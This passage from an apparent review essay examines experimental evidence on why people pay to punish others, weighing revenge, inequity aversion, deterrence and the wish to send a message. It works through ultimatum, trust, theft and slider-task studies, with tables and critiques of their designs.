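But revenge would produce much the same pattern. A punisher who got 10 cents had suffered a loss and was 80 cents behind the dictator, and so had reason to be angrier than someone who only heard that another person got 10 cents. The study shows that people care much more about how they are treated than about how strangers are treated, but not that they punished to prevent later mistreatment, which was impossible in a one-shot game.

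Researchers on the other side reply that people do understand the games. They use the term strong reciprocity for a willingness to repay kindness and punish unfairness even with no later benefit, and Fehr and Henrich write that a substantial fraction of people show it in anonymous one-shot encounters. If these people punished only because they couldn't tell one-shot encounters from repeated ones, they should behave the same way in both.

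Fehr and Fischbacher had responders play ten ultimatum games over 10 units, each with a new proposer. In one condition, proposers could see which offers the responder had refused before, so responders could benefit from a reputation for toughness. In the other condition, proposers couldn't see this history. Responders demanded more than 4 units on average when they could build a reputation and about 3 when they couldn't. Of the 94 responders, 82% raised their demands when a reputation was possible, and the rest kept them roughly constant. Fehr and Fischbacher conclude that refusals in the condition without reputations can't come from a failure to understand when reputation matters.

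This is a good reply to the claim that people can't tell the difference, but it doesn't rule out a weaker objection. A responder may lower their demand when told that nobody will see their record, but keep part of a habit learned where people do see it. Some of the remaining 3 units would then come from habit, whereas Fehr and Fischbacher attribute them to a willingness to punish unfairness at a cost. Both views predict that demands will fall without reaching zero.

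Players may doubt instructions that rule out future encounters and observers, so an experimenter first has to measure what they believe. Players could state the probability that they will meet the target again or that someone will identify them, and earn a bonus for accuracy. If most of the punishment comes from players who doubt the instructions, it may be strategic. If players who correctly answer zero punish just as much, a critic who still attributes the punishment to future encounters or observers has to argue that it comes from habits that operate despite what people believe.

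Such habits should respond to misleading cues. An experimenter could show some players a photograph of the target, or hang a picture of eyes on the wall, while making clear that nobody is watching and that the players will never meet. Krasnow and colleagues cite experiments in which pictures of eyes made people more generous, although one of these studies found that the effect didn't last. If similar cues increased punishment among players who correctly believed they couldn't benefit from it, this would support the habit account. A player who habitually punishes to look trustworthy should also punish less after a chance to share money with someone, because sharing makes the same impression.

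Another test is whether punishment declines with practice. Habits should weaken over many sessions in which players see that they never meet anyone again and that nobody learns what they did. This experience should not weaken a desire to see cheats suffer, though anger might fade simply because people get used to being cheated. The experimenter would therefore need a second group that sees just as many cheats but keeps meeting the same people.

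## Separating dislike of unequal payoffs from anger at the act

A player who secretly fines a stranger after the last round isn't trying to change anyone's behavior. But the stranger has usually gained by doing something wrong, so the player may be angry about the act or may just dislike having less money. Experimenters can separate these motives by varying the players' starting wealth, letting a computer choose the offence, or charging the player as much as the stranger is fined, so that the fine doesn't narrow the gap between them.

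### Poorer and richer thieves

Raihani and McAuliffe varied starting wealth in an online game with 280 potential victims. Each victim started with 70 cents and had a partner who started with 10, 30 or 70. The partner could steal 20 cents or do nothing, and the victim could then pay 10 cents to deduct 30 from the partner's money.

| Thief's starting money | Victim and thief after the theft | Victim and thief after a fine |
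|---|---|---|
| 10 cents | 50, 30 | 40, 0 |
| 30 cents | 50, 50 | 40, 20 |
| 70 cents | 50, 90 | 40, 60 |

In Raihani and McAuliffe's experiment, an average of 24.4% of players punished a partner who had stolen from them, and 11.7% punished one who hadn't. The difference was clear only when the thief ended up richer than the victim (p = 0.007). They concluded that people punish cheats because they dislike having less than the cheat, and found no evidence of a desire to return harm for harm.

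With about 47 players in each of its six conditions, the experiment could easily have missed a modest desire for revenge. The effect of a fine on inequality also depended on whether the thief was richer than the victim. By Fehr and Schmidt's formula, with the average α of 0.467 and β of 0.331, fining a thief who is poorer or level costs the victim the equivalent of 16.6 cents, made up of the 10-cent fee and 6.6 cents for ending up 20 cents further ahead. Fining a richer thief costs only 0.7 cents, because narrowing the gap from 40 cents to 20 is worth 9.3. A victim who values hurting a thief at 10 cents would therefore punish only the richer one, and would seem to care only about inequality.

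The three thefts may not seem equally wrong, either. A thief with 10 cents who robs someone with 70 has an excuse that a thief with 70 cents lacks, so a victim who punishes according to guilt might not punish the poorer thief. An experimenter could check this by asking players how wrong they thought each theft was.

A larger experiment gave a different result, suggesting that both the theft and the inequality mattered. Bone and Raihani, in a paper on revenge and equality as motives for punishment, report on 2,456 Americans whose partners could steal 20 cents from them. Those with access to 1:3 fines could pay 5 cents to take 15 from the partner, up to four times. Only 4% punished a partner who had stolen nothing, while 19% punished a thief who hadn't ended up richer than they were and 34% punished one who had.

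Bone, McAuliffe and Raihani (2016), in *Exploring the Motivations for Punishment*, tried to explain this conflict. The Americans had started with $1.10, and dropping from there to 90 cents may feel worse than dropping from 70 cents to 50 because the dollar digit falls to zero. Their fines were also cheaper relative to what they had. The 2012 experiment had included players from India as well as the United States.

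The new experiment had 1,200 potential victims, who started with 70 cents, $1.10 or $1.30. When the thief didn't end up richer, 12, 16 and 10 victims punished out of about 99 in each group, so neither the leading digit nor the relative cost seemed to matter. The players' country did:

| Share who punished a thief | United States | India |
|---|---|---|
| Thief didn't end up richer | 11% | 19% |
| Thief ended up richer | 27% | 50% |

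American players very rarely punished partners who had stolen nothing, while Indian players punished such partners about as often as they punished thieves who didn't end up richer. Bone and colleagues found the same difference when they reanalyzed the 2012 data, which included 130 victims from India and 97 from the United States. Raihani and McAuliffe's original conclusion therefore describes the Indian players better than the American ones.

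Bone and colleagues suggest that some Indian players were competing for status, which would give them a reason to fine partners whether or not those partners had stolen. But only 176 of the potential victims in the new experiment were from India, and the 50% is an estimate; the true value could be anywhere from 34 to 66%. The two groups of online workers also differ in many ways besides nationality.

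The same experiment tested whether victims were angry that the thief had spoiled an equal start. Of the thieves who ended up richer than their victims, some had started with the same amount as the victim and others with 20 cents less. This difference had no detectable effect on punishment. Fehr and Schmidt's formula predicts this, because the fine narrows the gap by 20 cents in both cases.

### Paying one unit to remove one

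Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2005), in *Driving Forces Behind Informal Sanctions*, ran a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with three players. If all three cooperated, each earned 36 tokens. If one defected, the defector earned 44 and the two cooperators earned 24 each. Players could then pay to reduce one another's earnings. For 93 players the ratio was 1:1, so each token spent removed one token from the target. For another 120, each token spent removed 2.5 from a defector or 3⅓ from a cooperator.

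| Share who punished | 1:1 | Stronger fines |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperators who punished defectors | 59.6% | 68.5% |
| Cooperators who punished cooperators | 0% | 6.8% |
| Defectors who punished defectors | 2.2% | 40.4% |
| Defectors who punished cooperators | 0% | 34.0% |

Defectors almost stopped punishing when a fine cost them as much as it took from the target, so punishing couldn't put them further ahead. Their spite therefore looks like a desire to outdo others, because a defector who simply enjoyed doing harm could still have punished at that price.

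Cooperators continued to punish, and those who did took about 8 tokens from a defector at either ratio. That cost them about 8 tokens at 1:1 and a little over 3 with the stronger fines. They seem to have decided how much the defector should lose and paid what it took. Under Fehr and Schmidt's formula, inequity aversion can't explain this. Falk and colleagues concluded that the main motive was a desire to harm people who had acted unfairly.

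The stronger fines also tested the rival model by Bolton and Ockenfels, in which players care about their share of the group's total. Under this model, players should punish cooperators, because fining cooperators removed more money per token than fining defectors. But 45 of the 73 cooperators punished only defectors.

A 1:1 fine can still make a group of three more equal. Suppose one cooperator pays 5 tokens to take 5 from the defector, so that payoffs of 24, 24 and 44 become 19, 24 and 39. The punisher is still 20 tokens behind the defector, but the standard deviation of the three payoffs falls from 9.4 to 8.5. Bone and Raihani point out that someone who wants equality within the group might pay for this reduction. Players also learned how much others had punished them, so some cooperators may have punished to send a message.

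Bone and Raihani's two-player game excludes the motive of equalizing payoffs across a group. When punishing cost the punisher as much as it took from the target (1:1), 3% of players punished a partner who had stolen nothing, 6% punished a thief who hadn't ended up richer than them, and 10% punished a thief who had. The difference between 6% and 10% could be chance, but players punished thieves significantly more often than non-thieves. Some people will therefore pay to hurt a thief even when it can't improve their relative position.

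These rates are much lower than the 59.6% in Falk's experiment, partly because that figure counts only cooperators. As a share of all 93 players, 31% punished a defector at 1:1. The rest of the difference could come from the third player, or from differences between students in a Zurich laboratory and online workers playing for cents. Both experiments suggest that anger at the act is enough to make some people punish, but their estimates of how many differ.

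The size of the fine also helps separate the two motives. When the thief was richer and each unit spent on punishment took three from the thief, Bone and Raihani's punishers chose the fine that made payoffs equal more often than any other. When the thief wasn't richer, they most often chose the largest fine. Stopping at equality is good evidence of inequity aversion, since someone who only wanted revenge would have no reason to stop there, though the price of larger fines may also have held punishers back. *Human punishment is not primarily motivated by inequality* (Marczyk, 2017) cites an experiment by Houser and Xiao in which punishers paid the same fee for a fine of any size, and most often left the target with less than they had themselves.

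### Inequality with nobody to blame

If people dislike inequality itself, they should pay to reduce it even when luck caused it. Dawes and colleagues gave random incomes to groups of four and let each player pay one unit to add or remove three units from someone else's income. Players tended to take from the richest and give to the poorest, although nobody had yet done anything wrong. Marczyk objects that players may have expected the rich to be stingy and punished them in advance. Crockett and colleagues avoided this problem in their trust game because the trustee had no further move after the computer's choice.

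Marczyk himself tested inequality without loss. He told 309 Americans that they had 100 points and that another player had taken 20 of their points, destroyed 20 or simply added 20 to their own score. The participant could then remove 30 of the other player's points for free. This is how many did so:

| What the other player did | Participant still ahead | Equal | Participant behind |
|---|---|---|---|
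| Took 20 of the participant's points | 39% | 47% | 75% |
| Destroyed 20 of the participant's points | 53% | 51% | 63% |
| Added 20 points to their own score | 19% | 14% | 18% |

When the other player gained without taking money from participants, those who ended up behind were no more likely to punish than those who did not. After a theft, however, participants who ended up behind were much more likely to punish. Inequality seems to have made people angrier about a loss without being a reason to punish by itself. Changing one condition at a time can mislead an experimenter when conditions interact in this way.

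The comparison is slightly uneven, however, because taking 20 points put the participant up to 40 behind, while the other two actions left a gap of at most 20, which may have been too small to bother people. Even so, a participant with the average α and β should have deducted points, since closing a 20-point gap is worth 9.3 points to them and ending up 10 ahead reduces that benefit by 3.3. Because deductions were free, it is hard to say what anyone would have paid for them. Marczyk also invented the other player, and some participants may have suspected this.

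In 2021, Deutchman and colleagues reported that revenge motivates punishment strongly and inequity aversion weakly. Two of the researchers describe the experiment in *The urge to punish is not only about revenge*, published in The Conversation. In one condition, a player could steal from another. In a second, a player could give the other money at no personal cost, and the money disappeared if the first player refused. Victims punished theft, but even without theft, players were more likely to punish when they had less than the other player.

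This conflicts with Marczyk's result, but refusing to give away money that would otherwise disappear is unkind, so some players who punished may have been angry about the refusal as well as about having less. In Marczyk's version, the other player could not help the participant.

Experimenters can also measure how much people dislike inequality and test whether this predicts punishment. Andersson, Testori and Lo Iacono (2026), in *Inequality aversion and prosocial punishment*, had 320 people in Nice divide money with strangers in a separate task before playing a one-shot public goods game. People who showed a stronger dislike of inequality in the task weren't more likely to punish free riders. In half the groups, a tax then redistributed some of the earnings, but this didn't significantly change the amount of punishment. The tax did seem to reduce punishment of richer players in groups whose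 members started with very unequal amounts of money, though Andersson and colleagues hadn't planned that analysis in advance.

### Six games for the same player

Most of these experiments compare groups of people, so they can't show whether one person has several motives or different people have different ones. Claessens and colleagues therefore had the same people play six games that combined all three controls. Their 2,010 participants came from samples chosen to represent adults in the United Kingdom (1,014) and the United States (996).

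The target could steal 20 pence or do nothing, and participants made all twelve punishment decisions in advance. In Games A to E, participants were the potential victim and started with 70 pence. In Game F, they started with 100 pence and were bystanders to a possible theft between two other players, who each had 70. Punishing cost 10 pence and removed 30 from the target, except in Game D, where it removed 10.

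| Game | Special feature | Punisher and target after the theft | Punisher and target after a fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Thief is still poorer | 50, 30 | 40, 0 |
| B | Theft makes them equal | 50, 50 | 40, 20 |
| C | Computer decides on the theft | 50, 50 | 40, 20 |
| D | 1:1 ratio | 50, 50 | 40, 40 |
| E | Thief ends up richer | 50, 70 | 40, 40 |
| F | Victim is a third party, left with 50 | 100, 90 | 90, 60 |

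In Game E, doing nothing after the theft is worth 50 − 20α to the punisher, while paying for the fine is worth 40 because it leaves the punisher and the thief with equal payoffs. An inequity-averse player therefore punishes if α exceeds 1/2. In Games A to D, the theft doesn't leave the punisher with less than the thief, so inequity aversion gives no reason to punish at any α.

Claessens and colleagues counted the people whose choices matched each of their nine strategies exactly:

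| Strategy | When it punishes | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never punish | Never | 42.0% | 44.9% |
| Avoid being behind | Theft in E | 6.6% | 6.2% |
| Egalitarian | Theft in E and F | 6.4% | 7.1% |
| Norm-enforcing | Theft in every game except C | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| Deterrent | Theft in A, B, D and E | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Revenge | Theft in A to E | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Competitive | Theft or no theft, in every game except D | 0.3% | 0.1% |
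| Get ahead | Theft in B and C | 0.2% | 0% |
| Antisocial | Only targets who didn't steal, in every game | 0% | 0% |
| No exact match | | 42.2% | 39.0% |

Between 6% and 7% of people in each country matched each of the two main inequality strategies, and under 2% matched either strategy for changing behavior (deterrent or norm-enforcing). Claessens and colleagues concluded that people who punish do so more often to reduce inequality than to change behavior.

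This finding rests on a minority of the punishers. Of the 1,137 people who punished at least once, 23% matched one of the two inequality strategies and 72% matched none of the strategies in the table. Some of the unmatched people punished every theft in all six games, including the computer's theft in Game C, a pattern for which the table has no row. They may have been angry at thieves and overlooked the computer's role. Another common response was to punish only the theft in Game F.

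People who never punished may also have had motives too weak for them to spend 10 pence on punishment. Someone with the average α, for example, wouldn't quite pay in Game E. Asked after the games, 72% of the people who never punished said they would have reduced someone's bonus if it had been free, but agreement with this statement was low among participants as a whole.

### Allowing for mistakes

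Exact matching is a strict test because a single slip disqualifies a person. If people make the decision they intend 95% of the time, only 0.95¹², or 54%, will make all twelve decisions as intended. Slips can also make people match a strategy they didn't intend. At that rate, about 28 out of 1,000 people who intend never to punish would punish by mistake only after the theft in Game E, and so seem to want to avoid being behind. Since 129 people matched that strategy, slips probably account for some of those matches but not most.

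Claessens and colleagues allowed for slips with a latent-strategy model, which doesn't assign individuals to a strategy. It includes the nine strategies and a tenth that punishes at random half the time. The predicted punishment rate for decision j is

θ_j = sum over strategies s of p_s × Pr(punish | s, j).

Here p_s is the share of people who follow strategy s. For example, if 10% of people are egalitarian and 90% never intend to punish, the predicted punishment rate after the theft in Game E is 0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.05, or 14%. Fitting the model finds shares that make the observed choices likely. When Claessens and colleagues estimated the error rate from the data, they got about 3%, so 5% is a reasonable assumption.

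In the model's estimates for both countries, never punishing was the most common strategy, followed by the egalitarian strategy. The norm-enforcing and get-ahead strategies came next, although only two people in the whole experiment matched the get-ahead strategy exactly.

The formula may explain this odd result, because it predicts the punishment rate for each decision separately and so ignores which choices came from the same person. Suppose that 10% of people punish only in Game E, another 10% punish only in Game F and the rest never intend to punish. The predicted rates are the same as when 10% are egalitarian and punish in both. If the computer program follows the published formula, it can distinguish these populations only by assuming that one of the strategies doesn't exist.

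Claessens and colleagues found that the estimates depended on which strategies they included. When they added a strategy that punishes only in Game F, the share for the egalitarian strategy fell and the share for avoiding being behind rose. They are wary of the new strategy because people who punish as third parties usually also punish those who harm them directly. Game F also has the largest gap between thief and victim, so people who punish in it could be reacting to either the theft or the inequality. A model that calculated the probability of each person's twelve choices together would make better use of the data.

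A separate task gives some support for the egalitarian label, because people who were more generous in it were more likely to fit the egalitarian strategy. However, they were also more likely to fit the strategy of never punishing. These two tendencies could cancel out in a simpler test, which might be why Andersson and colleagues found no link between inequity aversion and punishment.

### One choice with two names

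The six games can't show how common deterrence is, because all of them are one-shot. The largest group in the table could include many people who would punish readily if they expected to meet the thief again.

Claessens and colleagues measured deterrence indirectly. They reasoned that a person who wants to change behavior should punish a deliberate theft but not one chosen by a computer, because a target who made no choice has nothing to learn. This prediction is sensible for repeated games, but Crockett and colleagues treat the same difference in punishment as a sign of retribution.

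Crockett's interpretation is better supported in Crockett's own experiment, where the target never found out about the fine and so couldn't learn from it. The difference in the six games could fit either motive, but retribution is the more natural term when players know a game is one-shot.

Renaming the strategies doesn't change the ranking by itself. The deterrent, norm-enforcing and revenge strategies together match 50 people (2.5% of the sample), while the two inequality strategies match 265 (13%). But some of those 265 may have been punishing theft too. Someone with the average α and β who values hurting a thief at 6 pence would punish in Game E, where fining the thief costs them the equivalent of only 0.7 pence, but not in Games A to D. They would count as wanting to avoid being behind, although they wouldn't have paid without the theft.

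A seventh game could distinguish people who punish partly out of anger at the thief from people who care only about inequality. It would have the same payoffs as Game E, but a computer would decide whether the theft happens. The existing computer game can't separate these motives because its theft leaves the players equal, which removes the inequality as well as the thief. If most people who punish in Game E also punished in the new game, that would be strong evidence that they dislike being behind. If most of them didn't, anger at the thief must have been part of their motive.

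Only 62% of participants said they believed that their decisions had real consequences for others. Claessens and colleagues reply that people generally behave similarly in hypothetical games. But a player who doubts that the target exists may just be choosing what seems like the right answer. Analyzing the believers separately would show whether they follow the same pattern.

### What people say about their motives

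Asking punishers about their motives could help explain their choices, if their answers are reliable. After the trust games, Crockett and colleagues asked punishers to rate, on a five-point scale, how much deterrence and retribution had motivated them. The average was 3.06 for deterrence and 1.75 for retribution.

The researchers then compared these ratings with behavior. They measured deterrence by how much more a person spent on open punishment than on hidden punishment of trustees who had returned nothing. They measured retribution by how much more a person spent on hidden punishment when the trustee had chosen to return nothing than when the computer had. The correlation between ratings and behavior was 0.417 for deterrence (p = 0.004) and 0.017 for retribution (p = 0.913).

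People therefore seemed to know when they were punishing to deter but not when they were taking revenge. However, the p-values fit a sample of about 45 people, not all 111 punishers. With 45, the true correlation could be as high as 0.3 for retribution and as low as 0.14 for deterrence. Few people admitted to retribution, which also makes a correlation harder to find. The measure of deterrence also includes any wish to be heard.

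Claessens and colleagues found that people had partial insight into their own strategies. Participants who said they were enforcing norms, making payoffs equal, getting ahead, never punishing or choosing at random were more likely to follow the strategy they described. For the other strategies, including deterrence and revenge, there was no clear match between what participants said and what they did.

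The results for deterrence seem to conflict because the two experiments measured different behavior. People reported this motive accurately in Crockett's experiment. In the six games, however, the deterrent strategy means punishing deliberate theft and ignoring theft by the computer, which is close to Crockett's measure of retribution. People's stated motives did not clearly predict this behavior in either experiment, but only 15 people matched the deterrent strategy exactly, so the six games were unlikely to detect a link.

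When people's stated motives match their choices, they may only be inferring those motives from what they remember doing. Someone who has just punished a richer thief and spared poorer ones could conclude that they care about equality, even if they were just angrier at the richer thief. A better test would ask people for their motives after one game and use the answers to predict their choices in a new one, such as a game where a computer decides the theft and they end up with less than the other player. People who said they wanted equality should still punish in that game, while people who said the thief deserved it should stop.

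## Separating the message from the harm

Victims in Crockett's trust game spent more on open punishment than on hidden punishment, which fits both deterrence and a wish to be heard. To separate these motives, an experimenter has to vary the message the target receives independently of the target's loss.

### The communication confound

*Folk Retributivism and the Communication Confound* (Nadelhoffer, Heshmati and colleagues, 2013) raised a related problem with the evidence for retribution. In earlier studies, punishers could expect their targets to learn of the punishment, so a person who paid to punish a stranger might have been paying to express disapproval or to point out that a norm exists. Nadelhoffer and colleagues called this the communication confound and thought that all existing work suffered from it, although Abbink and colleagues had already kept proposers from seeing which of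 their offers responders rejected.

Three studies, including a survey and a decision about real money, tested whether people would punish a target who would never know they had been punished. People were no less likely to punish such a target than one who would find out.

This is good evidence that many people will punish without an audience, but it doesn't show that they are indifferent to having one. Suppose someone would pay up to 2 units to fine a cheat in secret and up to 3 to do so openly. If the fee is 1 unit, this person punishes in both cases, so a count of punishers shows no difference. Crockett and colleagues also measured how much people spent, which may be why they found a difference.

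Experimenters have offered messages in three ways. Some experiments let people send a free message alongside the usual punishment and check whether they punish less. Others let people send a message instead of punishing, which shows whether they want to speak but not what they would give up to do so. The most demanding design makes people choose between a harsh fine without an explanation and a mild fine with one, so they can send the message only by doing less harm.

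### Free messages

In a well-known 2005 study of free messages, *Emotion Expression in Human Punishment Behavior*, Xiao and Houser had 148 pairs of students at George Mason University each play one ultimatum game over $20. In 86 of the pairs, the responder also got a card for writing a message to the proposer, who received it with the decision. Proposers in these pairs knew about the cards but made offers similar to those in the other pairs.

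| Offer to the responder | Rejected without messages | Rejected with messages |
|---|---|---|
| $4 | 7 of 14 | 3 of 15 |
| $2 | 5 of 6 | 3 of 4 |
| Both together | 12 of 20 (60%) | 6 of 19 (32%) |

Of the 19 responders who could write a message and were offered $4 or less, 15 wrote something that independent readers classified as negative. Many of them took the money anyway, including one who accepted $4 and wrote, "You are lucky I'm broke!"

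The fall from 60% to 32% is large, but it is based on only 39 people. The one-tailed p-value is 0.04, and the margin of error on the fall is about 30 points either way. Time to cool off probably doesn't explain the fall, since responders in both groups had pen and paper and as much time as they liked.

Xiao and Houser suggest that writing may have made responders feel better, or that the message itself may have been a satisfying punishment. They also suggest that a responder may have feared that accepting $4 would look like accepting an inferior position, and used the message to deny accepting that position. This last explanation resembles the identity account of private refusals, except that the proposer reads the denial.

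Deterrence could also explain the result. Responders had nothing to gain from deterrence themselves, because the proposer had already chosen and the pair would not play again. But a responder who wanted the proposer to treat other people better could say so in a note and keep the $4. In *Punishment: Incentive or Communication?*, Sarin, Ho and colleagues found that people expect a costless punishment that communicates disapproval to work as well as one that imposes a cost. If so, a free message can replace a fine meant to deter as easily as one meant to express disapproval, and a fall in punishment when responders can send notes doesn't isolate the communicative motive.

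Two larger experiments found a much smaller effect. In *Communicating emotions, but not expressing them privately, reduces moral punishment*, Philippsen and colleagues had people play prisoner's dilemmas with a new partner in every round. A participant who cooperated with a defector lost 10 cents, while the defector gained 20. Participants could then spend money on punishment, and each cent they spent took 10 from the partner. The partners were in fact computer programs. In the first experiment, with 203 participants, those who could show their feelings to the partner on a picture scale punished defectors slightly less.

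The second experiment, with 1,681 participants, tested whether relief was responsible. After each round, one group sent the partner an emoji, another saved an emoji that the partner would never see, and a third did neither. People who sent an emoji punished exploitation less than people who had none to send (p = 0.007). Saving one privately had no detectable effect on such punishment (p = 0.573), but it made people more inclined to punish partners regardless of what those partners had done.

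The researchers contrast the emoji experiment with one by Dickinson and Masclet, in which players of a public goods game punished less after writing messages they knew would not be sent. Clicking on a face is a weaker way to vent emotion than writing, so the emoji experiment may have provided too little relief to reduce punishment.

There are also good reasons why sending an emoji had less effect than sending a note. An angry face doesn't explain anything, and participants chose it only 20% of the time after a partner defected, compared with 25% for the neutral face. Punishing was also cheap. Sending an emoji instead of a fine saved a participant between 1 and 3 cents, while writing a note instead of rejecting saved a responder at George Mason $4 or $2. At that price, a mild dislike of earning less than a partner is enough to make someone punish, whether or not they have already expressed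 their feelings.

### A harsh silent fine or a mild explained one

Molnar, Chaudhry and Loewenstein (2020), in *It's Not about the Money. It's about Sending a Message!*, wanted to know what people would give up to make the target understand. They first asked 194 people to imagine that a partner had given them 85% of the work for the same pay and was about to receive a surprise bonus of $1. Participants could cut the bonus by any amount and send one of four messages or none.

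Of these participants, 87% cut the bonus, and 40% took all of it. Among those who cut it, 63% chose a message that gave the reason, and only 8% chose one that revealed the loss without explaining it. A substantial minority preferred silence, including 23% of those who took the whole dollar. One of them wrote that the partner "does not deserve an explanation", so people can also use silence to express contempt.

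Participants in this study didn't have to choose between harm and explanation. For the main experiment, Molnar and colleagues recruited 1,959 people online and matched most of them in pairs. Each pair had to move 50 sliders on a screen to set positions, a deliberately dull task, and each person earned $1.50 however they divided the work. One person, the allocator, decided on the division but could only choose between doing 10 sliders and doing 5. The other person, the recipient, didn't know about this limit, so every recipient saw what looked like a greedy choice.

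Recipients then learned that both players would get a surprise bonus of $1. At no cost to themselves, they could leave the allocator's bonus alone, cut it by 50 cents or cut it by 90. An allocator who lost 90 cents would simply receive a 10-cent bonus, without learning that it could have been larger. The 50-cent cut came with a different message in each of four groups. These are the choices of the 805 recipients in the analysis:

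| Message with the 50-cent cut | No cut | 50 cents | 90 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 20% | 43% |
| Your bonus was cut | 31% | 26% | 42% |
| It was cut because you were unfair | 33% | 41% | 25% |
| Your partner cut it because you were unfair | 32% | 34% | 34% |

Attaching the reason to the 50-cent cut raised the share who chose it from 26 to 41%, while the share who chose the 90-cent cut fell from 42 to 25%. The share who made no cut hardly changed. Apparently, about two in five of the people who would have cut 90 cents settled for 50 so that the allocator would know why. The average cut fell from about 51 cents to 43, but a quarter of recipients still preferred to cut 90 cents without giving a reason.

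The experiment measures how much recipients valued explaining themselves only by how much harm they gave up to do so. Because punishing was free, it can't show how much of their own money recipients would have paid to explain themselves.

Fewer people chose the milder, 50-cent cut when the message told the allocator who was responsible, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.133). In a 2019 talk, Molnar and colleagues broke this result down by sex. When the message mentioned the partner's decision, the share choosing the 50-cent cut fell from 48% to 28% among women and rose from 35% to 40% among men. They suggest that some people want to stand up for themselves, while others fear retaliation or don't want to seem petty. A design that always reveals the punisher could therefore underestimate how many people want the target to understand.

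### Ruling out a lesson

A recipient who explains a cut may hope that the allocator will treat the next person better. Molnar and colleagues tested this by asking recipients, after they had chosen, how each option would affect the allocator's treatment of others. Recipients who expected the 50-cent cut to improve that treatment were more likely to have chosen it, so some of them probably did want to teach the allocator a lesson. But when the researchers adjusted for these expectations, the effect of adding a reason fell only from 15.0 to 12.4 percentage points and remained significant (p = 0.006).

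This makes it unlikely that deterrence explains the whole effect, but deterrence could still explain more than a sixth of it. A single rating measures someone's expectations only roughly, so adjusting for it removes only part of their influence. Recipients also rated only how much the allocator would improve, and someone who expects a small improvement may care about it a great deal.

The expectation that a punishment will reform its target is hard to separate from the explanation given to the target. Mott and Solomon (2025) found that when recipients were mistaken about which kind of punishment they had received, people predicted the recipients' future behavior from what the recipients believed, not from what had happened. So anyone who expects a fine to reform the target has a reason to explain it.

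*It's Not About the Money. It's About Sending a Message!* (2020), a longer version of the work, adds an observational study of real-world revenge stories. It concludes that deterrence alone can't explain why people want offenders to understand why they are being punished, a claim about as strong as the adjustment supports. Molnar, Chaudhry and Loewenstein published the work in 2023 with a new subtitle, *Avengers want offenders to understand the reason for revenge*.

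An experimenter could instead vary how useful deterrence would be. Some recipients would learn that the allocator is about to divide work for ten more people, and others that the allocator has finished. Teaching the allocator a lesson would matter much more in the first case, but recipients would have the same reason to want to be understood in both. If they gave up as much harm for an explanation when the allocator had finished as when more people were waiting, deterrence could hardly be their main motive.

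### The dispute over pure retribution

Molnar and colleagues also report very little evidence of purely retributive preferences. This seems to contradict Crockett's experiment, where punishers paid to fine trustees in secret and paid more when the trustee, rather than a computer, had chosen to return nothing.

Much of the disagreement is about what "retribution" means. Molnar and colleagues call people retributive if they want the wrongdoer to feel bad, and say that people who want the wrongdoer to have less money care about distributive justice. If retribution instead means harming someone because they deserve it, a secret fine can be retributive even though the target feels nothing. By that definition, many recipients in the slider experiment may have been retributive. In the group without messages, 63% of recipients cut the bonus even though the allocator would never know, and most of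 them chose the larger cut.

It is hard to tell how many of these recipients acted from retribution. Both players stood to earn $2.50 before any cut, so recipients who disliked unequal earnings had a reason to leave the bonus alone. But the recipient had to do at least four times as much work for the same money, and may have cut the bonus to balance pay against effort. A group in which a computer divided the work would show how many people cut the bonus for this reason. Crockett's experiment included such a comparison, so it is better evidence on whether people want to harm those who deserve it.

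The cost of punishing doesn't explain the difference. Punishing was free in Molnar's slider experiment and cost money in Crockett's, so we would expect more retribution from Molnar's recipients, not less. The type of offence could explain it, since betraying someone's trust may cause more anger than leaving them with a dull task. Still, being left with the task was unfair enough that most recipients cut the bonus in secret.

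The options recipients had are a more likely explanation. Molnar and colleagues looked for retribution by comparing the group without messages with the group whose message revealed the cut but not the reason. The share who chose the 50-cent cut rose from 20% to 26% (p = 0.172). But recipients could make the allocator aware of a loss only by taking 40 cents less from them. A recipient who wanted the allocator both to suffer and to lose money might well have kept the larger cut, so this comparison would miss them. Offering a 90-cent cut with and without notice would be a fairer test.

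The estimate is also imprecise. The true effect of revealing the loss could be anywhere from a fall of 3 points to a rise of 15. Adding the reason had an estimated effect of 15 points, so the data are consistent both with no wish to make the allocator suffer and with a wish about as strong as the wish to explain.

Molnar and colleagues make a stronger case when they criticize the comparison of open and hidden punishment. A trustee who learns of a fine knows what he did, so he both feels the loss and can guess the reason for it. They argue that most of the gap between open and hidden punishment comes from wanting the target to understand rather than wanting him to suffer. Their own results suggest this, but are too uncertain to show how much each motive contributes to the gap in Crockett's experiment.

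### Hurting, informing and relieving

A free message in an ultimatum game may hurt the target, inform the target and relieve the sender all at once. A later experiment shows that messages can hurt. In *Avoiding the sharp tongue* (2009), Xiao and Houser found that people in one-shot dictator games divided money more fairly partly because they wanted to avoid written disapproval. If such messages are unpleasant enough to change how people divide money, a responder who writes "Thanks For Nothing" may be punishing the proposer at no cost.

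The slider experiment separates the desire to hurt from the desire to inform better than the ultimatum game does. Recipients expected an allocator who learned the reason for the 50-cent cut to feel hardly worse than one who learned only of the cut (−45 versus −43, on a scale from −100, very bad, to 100, very good). Yet many took 40 cents less from the allocator so that they could give the reason.

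People can punish because they expect relief, even if it never comes. *The paradoxical consequences of revenge* (2008) reports that people expect to feel better after punishing, but that punishers keep thinking about the offender while people who don't punish move on. We therefore can't tell whether people punished for relief by measuring their mood afterward.

Mario Gollwitzer and his colleagues asked whether people who take revenge need the offender to understand why, or only to suffer. In *What makes revenge satisfactory*, Gollwitzer and Denzler (2009) varied whether the offender suffered through revenge or bad luck, and whether he signalled that he understood why. To measure whether participants had achieved their goal, they tested how readily aggressive words came to mind, on the theory that people stop thinking about a goal once they achieve it. The signs of a fulfilled goal were strongest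 when participants had taken revenge and the offender understood why.

Gollwitzer, Meder and Schmitt (2011), in *What gives victims satisfaction when they seek revenge?*, followed this with three experiments on students who believed a partner had treated them unfairly. Jarrett (2011), in *What makes revenge sweet?*, describes the results, which were mixed at first. When the partner had marked an essay unfairly, students were as satisfied if he lost money in a lottery as if they could punish him themselves. Among the students who took revenge, those whose partner wrote back that he saw his mistake tended to be more satisfied.

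The last experiment gave the clearest answer. Each student earned raffle tickets with a partner, who then proposed to keep most of them. The student could take some of the partner's tickets away. Students who did so were more satisfied than those who didn't, but only if the partner replied that he understood the punishment.

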